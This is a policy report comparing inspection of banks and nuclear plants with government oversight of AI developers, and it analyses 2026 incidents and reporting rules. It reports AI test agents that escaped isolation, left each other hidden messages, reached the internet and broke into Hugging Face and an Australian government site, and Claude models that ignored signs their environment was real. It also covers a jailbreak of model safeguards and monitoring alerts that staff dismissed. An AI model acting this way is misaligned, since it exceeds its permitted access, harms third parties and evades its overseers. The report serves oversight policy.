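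Some reports carry almost no information by design. Cannabis is illegal under federal law, so banks must keep filing reports on customers that run state-legal cannabis businesses. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) found that about 80% of these reports record only the customer's trade and flag nothing suspicious about the transaction. Banks also file more reports because they fear punishment, as the "crying wolf" model predicts. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on TD Bank and two smaller firms in fiscal year 2025.

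The costs fall mostly on the companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 banks in 2020 and found that complying with the anti-money-laundering rules accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. In the same review, more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used the reports. To reduce the work for banks, FinCEN and the banking regulators told them in October 2025 that they need not record why they decided not to file a report. *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings. That figure covers more than suspicious-activity reports, and the number of those reports has kept rising.

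### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They work there full time, walking around the plant and watching tests and repairs. They are also the first officials to look into an accident. Specialists from regional offices join them for larger inspections.

NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, spreads inspections across seven areas, from preventing accidents to radiation protection and security. Inspectors check only small samples of each area, which they choose by risk. They are meant to favor watching work in progress over reading records, and to use their own initiative where the written procedures don't fit. Plants also report a set of performance indicators. If an indicator crosses a threshold, or an inspection finds a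 serious problem, the plant gets extra, deeper inspections under rules that everyone knows in advance.

The NRC grades its findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. It deliberately limits what inspectors track. They pass minor problems to the company and may not keep their own running tally of them, although a twice-yearly review can check whether the company has missed a trend. This lets inspectors concentrate on more serious problems, but it could hide a pattern of small faults.

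### The blocked lines at Oconee

Resident inspectors caught a serious problem in 2010 at Oconee, a South Carolina plant where Duke Energy ran three reactors. The plant had a backup facility for shutting the reactors down safely if the normal and emergency systems failed. The facility included a "letdown line", a pipe that lets water out so the reactor's cooling system does not overfill.

On 11 October 2009, while Unit 1 was shut for refuelling, workers tested its letdown line and no water came through. Pieces of a valve's gasket had broken off and clogged a filter. The company repaired Unit 1 but did not test Units 2 and 3, which had the same type of valve. It argued that the fault was a one-off and that operators could in any case send the water around a blocked filter (Lochbaum, 2011, *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010*).

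The resident inspectors checked both claims. They learned that the valve's manufacturer had told the company in November that valves in the other units were just as vulnerable. They also found that the alternative route depended on opening valves inside the reactor's containment building, where nobody could go during an accident. They kept asking, and the company finally tested Unit 2 on 20 February 2010 and Unit 3 three days later, and found that debris had blocked both.

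NRC's *Final Significance Determination of One Yellow Finding and One White Finding* (2010) states that an action plan the company submitted on 18 December 2009 described the unusable route as available. NRC staff relied partly on this plan when they judged the company's response. With accurate information, they would probably have reconsidered or investigated much further.

The rules allowed the backup system to be out of order for up to seven days. Since December 2008, Unit 2's system had been unable to work whenever the reactor was running. The NRC issued the company a yellow finding for failing to keep the system working in all three units and a white finding for delaying checks of the other two. It waived a $70,000 fine for the inaccurate plan because the company had corrected its procedures and had a clean recent record.

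The case is good evidence for giving inspectors the right to follow up, but weaker evidence for keeping them on site constantly. Inspectors had been on site while Unit 1's line was blocked for as much as 16 months, but the company's own routine test exposed the fault. The inspectors helped by doubting an explanation and knowing the plant well enough to disprove it.

### Other catches, and what inspectors missed

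Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, describes two more successes. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the owner reported an oil leak in an emergency cooling system, then withdrew the report after deciding the leak was too small to matter. The resident inspectors pointed out that the system ran for minutes in a test but might have to run for hours in an accident. The owner recalculated, found that the oil would run out, and reported the problem again. The manufacturer later recalled the broken part from other plants. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, inspectors noticed that a routine test disabled both emergency pumps while the reactor was operating. Workers had been running the test that way since 1973, so dozens of earlier inspections had overlooked it.

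A visiting team also found an important problem at Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska. The plant had a written plan to hold back floods by stacking sandbags on top of its floodgates. In September 2009 inspectors asked the staff to demonstrate it. They couldn't, because the tops of the gates were too narrow to hold enough sandbags, according to Robles (2012), in *Closure Memorandum*, an internal NRC document. Reading the plan alone would not have revealed this. The plant then bought more pumps and made new flood barriers. The river flooded in the summer of 2011. Lochbaum (2011), in *The NRC In Action*, written during the flood, praised the NRC for reducing the risk but would not claim that it had prevented an accident.

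These are chosen examples, and Lochbaum's report also describes failures. In 2010 the NRC reported on 14 events serious enough to need a special inspection. Nearly all resulted from faults that the owners, and often the NRC, already knew about. At Surry in Virginia, an overheated part started a fire in one control room, and the company closed its file without investigating. Seven months later the same kind of part caught fire in the other control room. At Indian Point in New York, the NRC let a reactor keep running although a safety liner had leaked since at least 1993. As at Silicon Valley Bank, people had recorded the problem but had not fixed it.

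Lochbaum estimated that inspectors audited about 5% of each plant's activities, so each fault they found represented 19 similar items that nobody had checked. He wanted each finding to also raise the question of why the owner had not found the fault first. That would let inspectors learn more from a small sample without collecting much more information.

In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with related measures, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It kept the two resident inspectors at each plant. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the staff paper behind the vote, argued that the industry had become safer. Events that could have led to core damage had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and unplanned shutdowns had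 roughly halved since the early 2000s. But inspection may be one reason for the improvement. If so, the improvement is weak evidence that plants need less inspection, and the effect of the cuts will take years to appear.

King also describes an abandoned plan to rely more on indicators. NRC staff had hoped to design better indicators and then drop the inspections that these made unnecessary. They gave up on a complete overhaul after plant owners pointed out that the agency could already see the underlying data. Extra indicators may add little where officials already have wide access.

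### Regulatory capture

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets out the agency's defences against regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to favour the companies they inspect. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers must, where possible, watch each inspector at work every year, ask whether the inspector checks the company's information independently, and record a judgement of the inspector's objectivity. The rules also guard against hostility towards a company, which critics of supervision fear as much as leniency.

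The NRC has relaxed its limit on how long a resident inspector can stay at one site. Rules from NRC (2013) set the limit at seven years. The March 2025 version of the same chapter omits it, and in June 2026 a notice from NRC (2026) raised the maximum at nuclear fuel facilities from seven years to ten. Longer stays preserve the kind of knowledge that mattered at Oconee, but they also give inspectors more time to lose objectivity through familiarity.

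It is hard to tell how well any of these remedies work, because a captured inspector and an honest inspector at a well-run plant would both report few problems. The Oconee inspectors were not captured, since they pressed a company that wanted them to stop. The tolerance of the leak at Indian Point may have come from capture, or from a technical judgement that Lochbaum thought wrong.

The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests a further weakness in the usual remedies. Supervisors told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. If that account is right, supervisors' reluctance to act came from the top of the agency, and moving examiners between banks every few years would not have reduced it.

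### Information the company has selected

Even a large team of supervisors mainly reads what the company prepares for it. Silicon Valley Bank's own models showed that it was breaching its limits on interest-rate risk. The bank responded by changing the models' assumptions, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. At the Oconee nuclear plant, the company's plan was wrong.

Of the remedies regulators tried, the most successful in these cases was making the company do something that officials could watch. A flow test settled the dispute at Oconee, and a request to stack sandbags settled the one at Fort Calhoun. Checking a company's statement against an outside source also worked when the valve manufacturer contradicted Duke Energy. Penalties for false information look less effective, at least when the fine is very small for a large company and the regulator waives it.

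Demonstrations would also work for monitoring AI developers. Suppose the invented developer Norwell reports that experts review 90% of changes to its training system. An official could have known faults inserted into a few proposed changes and count how many the reviewers catch. The result would be much harder to embellish than the percentage, and would take far less reading than the full record of reviews.

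### Where AI differs

The NRC can scale its response to the estimated chance of damage to a reactor's core. According to Lochbaum, an event that raises this chance tenfold usually brings a special inspection team, and larger increases bring more senior ones. The estimates are far from exact. For floods above a certain height at Fort Calhoun, the NRC put the chance of core damage at 100%, while the company put it between 19% and 24%. But both were estimating the same quantity, and either figure was high enough to justify the repairs. If an AI supervisor found that Norwell had halved its human review, the supervisor could not tell whether the risk had doubled or hardly changed, so the company could dispute every request for action.

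AI also changes faster. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not have enough time to prevent its collapse, even though it came 16 months after the first findings on withdrawals. Norwell went from a new model to a new training run in 13 weeks. A nuclear plant changes so little that inspectors could still catch a bad testing habit after more than 35 years, but an AI developer may have replaced a risky practice, or made it riskier, before an examiner finishes writing about it. AI supervisors would therefore need authority to act on an early finding while still gathering evidence.

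Governments also have few people who could do the job. Placing two resident inspectors at each of nine developers would take only 18 people, but it would be hard to find 18 who understand the work well enough to reject a bad explanation. Wills suggests recruiting people who want public service and real authority. But someone with the skill to question Norwell's researchers could probably earn several times as much by joining them.

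The NRC could narrow its inspections in 2026 because it had 25 years of records showing which ones rarely found anything. An AI supervisor would start without such records, so for the first few years it would have to check some subjects partly to learn whether they were worth checking.

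## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about warning

AI developers have no inspection record like that of banks or nuclear plants, but several incidents in 2026 have fairly detailed timelines. In June the US government ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off two models. The same month an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission, and in July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests. These cases are the closest available evidence on how warnings about frontier AI are passed on, though they include only incidents that someone eventually noticed and made public.

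### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

Before Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, it privately told senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. No general federal law required the warning. The first steps of the warning process worked well, because Anthropic found the danger, understood it and told people who could act.

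At first, Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of companies and institutions, and the government prepared to make a version available to major federal agencies, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that the model also helped prompt the June executive order on voluntary testing.

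A second warning went much less smoothly. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited group and Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks, to the public. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and Amazon discussed it with officials. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers.

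The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Administration officials told FOX Business that it unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model, and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also complained that the order gave no details of the government's concern. A source close to the company told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call either, and only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

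The public statements don't establish who was right about the danger, but the order was poorly targeted even if the officials were right, because an American could exploit the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, which probably made the safeguards harder to repair. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

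In response to the order, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and held daily virtual meetings with the government. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the shutdown made the model safer.

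Part of the problem was that the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. According to Anthropic, every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak. If so, finding one is almost no evidence that a model is unusually dangerous, and officials need to know how much it lets an attacker do. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company announced that it was developing a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A scale agreed before the release might have led to a narrower response or a faster repair.

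Neither broad collection nor targeted monitoring by the government produced this second warning. It came from another company that had tested the product.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The rest come from press reports, including The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

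| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet and used a message board they had improvised | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the message board | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and later resumed testing | Security leaders, who did not know about the message board |
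| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which contained the intrusion and called the FBI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the hack had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A separate alert led OpenAI to investigate and make the connection | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
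| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI had a relevant fact more than six weeks before the intrusion. Collection had at least partly worked, but the finding did not stand out to the people who later needed it. The on-call staff saw the alert in June but made the wrong decision. In July OpenAI responded to a different problem, the outage, and its repairs happened to erase the message board. By 8 July the agents had built another and were back on the internet.

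The volume of records may have contributed. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up (The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. If the sources are right, a government that received all the same records would also have struggled to keep up, with fewer people who understood them.

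How unreasonable the decision on 27 June was depends partly on how many similar alerts staff had rightly dismissed, and the public accounts don't include that figure. But the blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that nobody should dismiss models that message each other or reach the internet. This seems right for a test whose design ruled out both. The post also notes that OpenAI wrote in a summary of its findings that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but used "could" in the full technical report.

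An earlier response would have had to be stronger than the repairs of 5 July, which the agents got around within three days. Stopping the tests until staff understood what had happened would almost certainly have prevented the July break-in, because the agents attacked while trying to solve test questions.

Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

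### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the best record of what happened inside a government. In November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged by date. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent viewed some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

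It took 92 days for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate delay | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody had yet found it among billions of test and training runs |
| OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI was "validating and investigating the facts" |
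| Staff noticed the email | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days | It had gone to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked daily |
| Services Australia took the site offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Staff were confirming that the weakness was real |
| The Prime Minister's office and AI Safety Institute heard | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Staff had rated the incident "low" in impact and briefed their own minister's office first |

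ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation for the second delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach around three weeks before that meeting. It is not publicly known whether the chief executive knew about the breach at the time.

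The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it because it began searching old records for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face incident. A duty to report within 72 hours, like New York's, would have cut the time between finding the breach and reporting it from 29 days to three, if the duty had covered this kind of breach. The Australian government would still not have been told until mid-August, about eight weeks after the event, because OpenAI had to find the breach before it could report it.

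Delays inside the government were shorter. When a ministerial adviser asked on 19 September whether Services Australia had contacted the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief said no, because his team had concentrated on confirming and containing the breach. They had treated the case as an ordinary flaw in an old website. By that standard "low" was a reasonable rating, and Marles too later called the impact relatively minor. But the same email was also evidence that an AI agent would break into a government system to answer a research question, which mattered to people far outside the agency. This was the most important information officials had received, but their usual assessment form had no place for it.

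The government then ordered a Rapid Review, led by the Prime Minister's department. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting and a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI model.

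These two ideas could conflict. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep investigating or consult its lawyers before it tells anybody. The review therefore also suggested exploring "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use a company's own report against it. Piper Alderman noted that the government's announcement of its planned safety law did not mention these protections.

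### Tests that were not isolated

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

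Access to more of Anthropic's documents would probably not have warned an official about the internet connection. The company set up the tests as simulations, so a test plan would most likely have described them that way. The quickest way to find the fault would have been to try to reach an outside website from inside the test. Like the sandbag demonstration at Fort Calhoun, this would have tested the safeguard directly instead of relying on what the company believed about it.

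People outside the developers found some of the other evidence. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that as early as 13 May OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face and used them to send unusual files to its servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that he and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers believed the probing went further than its August report described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

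The victims and these researchers did not need access to an AI developer, because the agents had left traces on other people's computers. An official who collects information only from developers, however broadly, would miss these traces. It would cost little to give victims a place to report suspected AI attacks and have somebody compare the reports. But such reports can reveal a danger only after a model has got out, so they would not help with a model that stays inside the company.

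### What different reporting rules could have caught

The middle column of this table follows from the record above, although several failures involved more than one step. The last two columns are inferences that assume a company would have obeyed a well-written duty to report and an outsider with broad access could have searched internal records. No one has tested either assumption.

| Episode | Step that failed | Would a targeted duty to report have caught it? | Would only broad access have caught it? |
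|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June | Decision and response, though the government disputes this | Officials already knew | No |
| Probing of Hugging Face, 13 May | Collection or analysis at OpenAI | Probably not, as OpenAI apparently missed its significance | Perhaps, if somebody had searched the logs |
| Internet access and messages, late May | Salience | Probably, if the duty covered any escape from a test's limits | No, but an assessor might have connected the signs |
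| Alert of 27 June | Decision | Probably, under the same duty | No |
| Medicare breach, to 12 August | Collection | No | Perhaps, if somebody had searched the logs |
| Medicare breach, 12 August to 10 September | Response by OpenAI, which was slow to tell the victim | Yes | No |
| Medicare breach, 10 to 19 September | Salience inside the government | Officials already had the report | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Collection, since the tests were not isolated as intended | Only once Anthropic had noticed | Unlikely from documents, but a practical check might have |

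On this reading, a targeted duty would have helped in three of the eight rows, and broad access was the only plausible remedy in two. In those two, an outsider would have had to search an enormous set of records for something the company had not yet found. OpenAI eventually did this with its own staff and its latest monitoring tools, after it had learned what to look for from a public embarrassment.

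A useful reporting duty would have been simple to write. It would have covered any case in which a model escaped the limits of a test or entered a system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. Its drafters would not have had to foresee a new kind of danger, because California's law already covers loss of control, though only after death or injury.

The right rule is easier to write after the event, and a low threshold would also bring in many trivial reports, because an agent that opens a forbidden web page has technically escaped a limit. A report would not have guaranteed a response either. If OpenAI had told the US government in early June that agents in a test had reached the internet, an official might well have filed the report as a minor technical fault, as staff in Canberra did with an actual break-in.

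Broad access might have helped even without leading to a discovery. An embedded assessor who talked to the internal team in May and the security leaders in July could have told each group what the other knew. The table does not credit broad access with this benefit, because it depends on the assessor asking the right people at the right time. OpenAI's own managers did not make the connection, although they were better placed to do so.

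### How far voluntary sharing goes

Anthropic's first warning about Mythos and OpenAI's email to Services Australia both seem to have been voluntary, but the first came before release and the second came 83 days after the breach. It is therefore hard to say in general whether officials can count on companies to come forward.

From 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included sharing information about risks with governments and with each other. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public conduct matched those commitments. The average score was a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where 11 companies received no points.

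The study scores companies on their public conduct, which is a poor guide to whether they warn governments privately. It gives no credit for telling officials about a danger in confidence, so it may understate how much governments heard. It can also overrate a company that publishes a great deal. The highest scorer in 2025 took four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. That one late email shows that a company with a good record on published policies can still be slow to warn a government, though it does not discredit the scores.

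### Easterly's weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, responded to the summer's incidents by proposing an AI risks council to connect information to decisions (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, 2026). At weekly meetings, technical leaders from the main US developers and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models.

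The council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals was, and what to do now if it were true. After each meeting it would write a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario, what members didn't know, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or tell the president about the gravest risks. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law. She ran a similar partnership with technology companies at her agency, and thinks it lacked a regular schedule and the power to make anything happen.

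The Hugging Face dates allow a rough test of the idea. Companies can tell a council only what their representatives know, and even the leaders of OpenAI's security response did not know about the message board in early July. A council that met in June would probably not have heard about it.

Broad collection could have been more useful after 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. An official with every developer's contact details could have asked all of them that day to check their logs for signs that the agent was theirs. OpenAI did not do so until 20 July, and only after a separate alert, so asking might have saved three or four days. Those days mattered because OpenAI's agents were still breaking into its own internal systems until 19 July.

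In the Fable 5 case, a council might have usefully slowed the government down. Officials would have had to write out the evidence against the alarming interpretation, and Anthropic could have responded before the order went out. But competitors would also take part, and one could exaggerate a flaw in a rival's model, or play it down because it expects the same treatment later.

### Is this like 2001?

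Easterly compares the incidents with the summer before the September 11 attacks, when the signs were visible but nobody put them together in a way that prompted action. The comparison fits events inside OpenAI well. One team had a specific lead in May, other staff had another in June, and the people who dealt with the July outage did not have all the information. The FBI's Phoenix memo similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

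It fits the US government less well. In 2001 agencies already held many of the leads, but nothing in the public record suggests that officials held any of OpenAI's early signals in 2026. A council can only assemble reports it receives, so Easterly's plan depends on companies being candid or on a duty to report, which she does not propose.

The 2001 record also supports her proposal to make one official responsible for what happens next more than her proposal for a weekly classified assessment. The domestic agencies had no plan in 2001, and a responsible official would directly address that. The weekly assessment is less clearly a remedy, because the president already received frequent warnings that year. If every assessment contained the most dangerous plausible story, the official might soon read them as routine. Requiring the evidence against each story should help, as would a rule allowing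 most weeks to end with no action.

Easterly also cites the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, which all followed warnings that people discounted. She accepts that not every warning deserves drastic action. But her examples are all disasters, so they have the same bias as the famous intelligence failures. To decide how hard to push each week, the council would also need a record of the warnings that came to nothing.

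### Plans and triggers agreed in advance

The idea of preparing responses before a warning arrives is older than these incidents. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, foreign theft of model weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. Remedies under discussion at the time included preparedness plans, hotlines and agreed triggers for action. Two of the three scenarios broadly resemble the events of 2026, though the safeguards at issue in Fable 5 concerned cyberattacks rather than biological weapons.

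A hotline would have helped modestly in Australia. It would have avoided the day and a half that OpenAI's email sat unread, but the staff who answered would still have needed to confirm the flaw and might still have rated it low. A written plan could have saved more time. If it had required staff to inform the AI Safety Institute whenever an AI agent enters a government system without permission, whatever the damage, the institute could have learned of the breach on 11 September instead of the 19th. But the plan would have needed to exist before anyone thought such a breach was likely.

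OpenAI has since adopted its own trigger. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes if monitoring detects a problem, and that unresolved problems will automatically pause the work. On 27 June a person had to decide to stop the test, whereas under the new rule it should stop unless somebody resolves the problem, which makes inaction safer. OpenAI also ran an automated reviewer over some records from the Hugging Face incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

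The word "unresolved" is likely to be the weak point. If the reviewer raises many false alarms, pauses will become disruptive, and staff under pressure to finish a test may mark problems as resolved too readily. Running the reviewer on a known incident shows how many dangerous actions it catches, but not how often it would interrupt harmless work. An outside assessor could check for both problems with little effort by asking for the number of alerts, how long each took to close, and a random sample of the explanations.

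Government triggers also need a range of possible responses. By both sides' accounts, officials in June went within a day from a phone call to an order that shut down two models for everyone. A sequence of steps agreed in advance might have begun with a deadline for Anthropic to reproduce the jailbreak, followed by a block on the particular use it opened up, and a full suspension only if those steps failed or the severity scale put the flaw near the top. Officials would still need to act faster when harm is imminent. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. On that estimate, a council that meets weekly would need someone with the authority to act between meetings.

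## What broad collection costs in privacy, secrecy and security

Searching a developer's old records can uncover an incident that nobody noticed at the time, as OpenAI's search did with the Medicare breach. But an outsider with the same access could read many records that have nothing to do with danger. That could harm users, employees and companies, and information that is harmless to one of them can be very sensitive for another.

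### Users, employees and companies

People discuss illnesses, divorces and clients' contracts with AI models, and the developer often keeps a record. Officials might need these conversations to find out whether somebody was getting help with a weapon, but they would not need them to notice that a company's research was speeding up.

Employees' messages contain gossip, complaints about managers and half-formed ideas as well as evidence about safety. They can also identify someone who raised a concern in confidence. Officials can also lose evidence if staff respond to the loss of privacy by no longer writing their concerns down.

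Companies want to protect their training methods, plans, customer lists and model weights. Some of this has only commercial value, but stolen weights are dangerous to everyone because a thief can run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of information threatens each group, assuming that officials receive it in confidence.

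| Information | Threat to users | Threat to employees | Threat to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training-system changes that experts review | None | None, unless the team is tiny | Very slight |
| Notice that a model escaped the limits of a test | None | Slight | Slight, mostly embarrassment |
| Computing power used for each purpose | None | None | Moderate, as it can reveal strategy |
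| Training methods and plans | None | None | Severe |
| Model weights | Slight, as models can memorise personal data | None | Severe |
| Staff messages and interview notes | Slight | Severe | Moderate |
| Users' conversations | Severe | None | Moderate |

The facts that would have given the earliest warning about Norwell, such as the fall in human review, are near the top of the table, as is the notice that would have helped most with OpenAI's agents in May and June. Officials could therefore get much of the most useful information without reading anyone's messages.

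### One store of many secrets

Wills warns that supervisors who hold companies' secrets may become a target for hackers. US agencies have had several breaches of this kind.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, disclosed that intruders had stolen its background investigation files. The files covered applicants' health, finances and criminal history, as well as their relatives and acquaintances, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted by breach of OPM’s background investigation databases*. Together with a related theft of personnel records, the breach affected about 22.1 million people. The agency first thought the intruders had taken 1.1 million people's fingerprints, but OPM (2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million after staff found archived records they had not analysed before. An agency that collects widely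 may not know what it has lost, and the people affected cannot change their fingerprints.

The second case involved industrial secrets. High-risk chemical plants had to send the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) details of their chemicals, weak points, alarms and barriers, and the names of people who needed vetting for terrorist links. In January 2024 an intruder gained access to a device connected to the system holding this information. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that the data was encrypted and that investigators found no evidence of theft, but the agency had to warn everyone affected. Congress had let the programme lapse in July 2023, yet the agency still held vetting records going back to 2015. Deleting them would have reduced the risk with little downside.

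The closest parallel to AI supervision is a breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that an intruder had read staff emails through an account with administrator privileges. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which the OCC used in its examinations. According to BeyondMachines' *U.S. Treasury's Comptroller reports email breach exposed sensitive financial institution data*, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then sharply reduced the information they shared with the agency electronically. If that report is right, the breach also reduced the OCC's ability to monitor banks.

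A central store of AI secrets would increase the risk of a breach even if the government protected it as well as the companies protect their own copies. Suppose each of nine developers has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, so that an average of 0.45 companies a year lose secrets. If the government also keeps a copy of everything, with the same 5% chance of a breach, the average nearly doubles to 0.88, and a breach of the government's copy would expose all nine companies at once. A foreign intelligence service would also have a stronger motive to attack the central store than to attack any one company.

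Officials seem aware that submitted models could be stolen. Under the unpublished US testing framework, the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These measures would make theft harder, but every additional copy of a model still needs protecting.

### Secret criteria and disfavoured companies

Officials who lawfully hold a company's secrets can still use them to punish the company for political reasons, or use them for a purpose other than the original one. For example, they might collect staff messages to look for dangerous models and later search those messages for leaks to journalists. Wills also warns that the scope of supervision could gradually expand.

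Outsiders can detect favouritism only if they know the standard officials are supposed to apply. Secrecy about that standard was a central complaint in August 2026, when the White House declined to publish its framework for testing models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. ARI, which wants stricter federal rules, complained that only technology companies would know what was in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work, where people could see and question it.

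The Cato Institute's Juan Londoño welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but worried about its vague criteria, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. By August, he argued in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) that the secrecy was harmful. People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have made much the same complaint.

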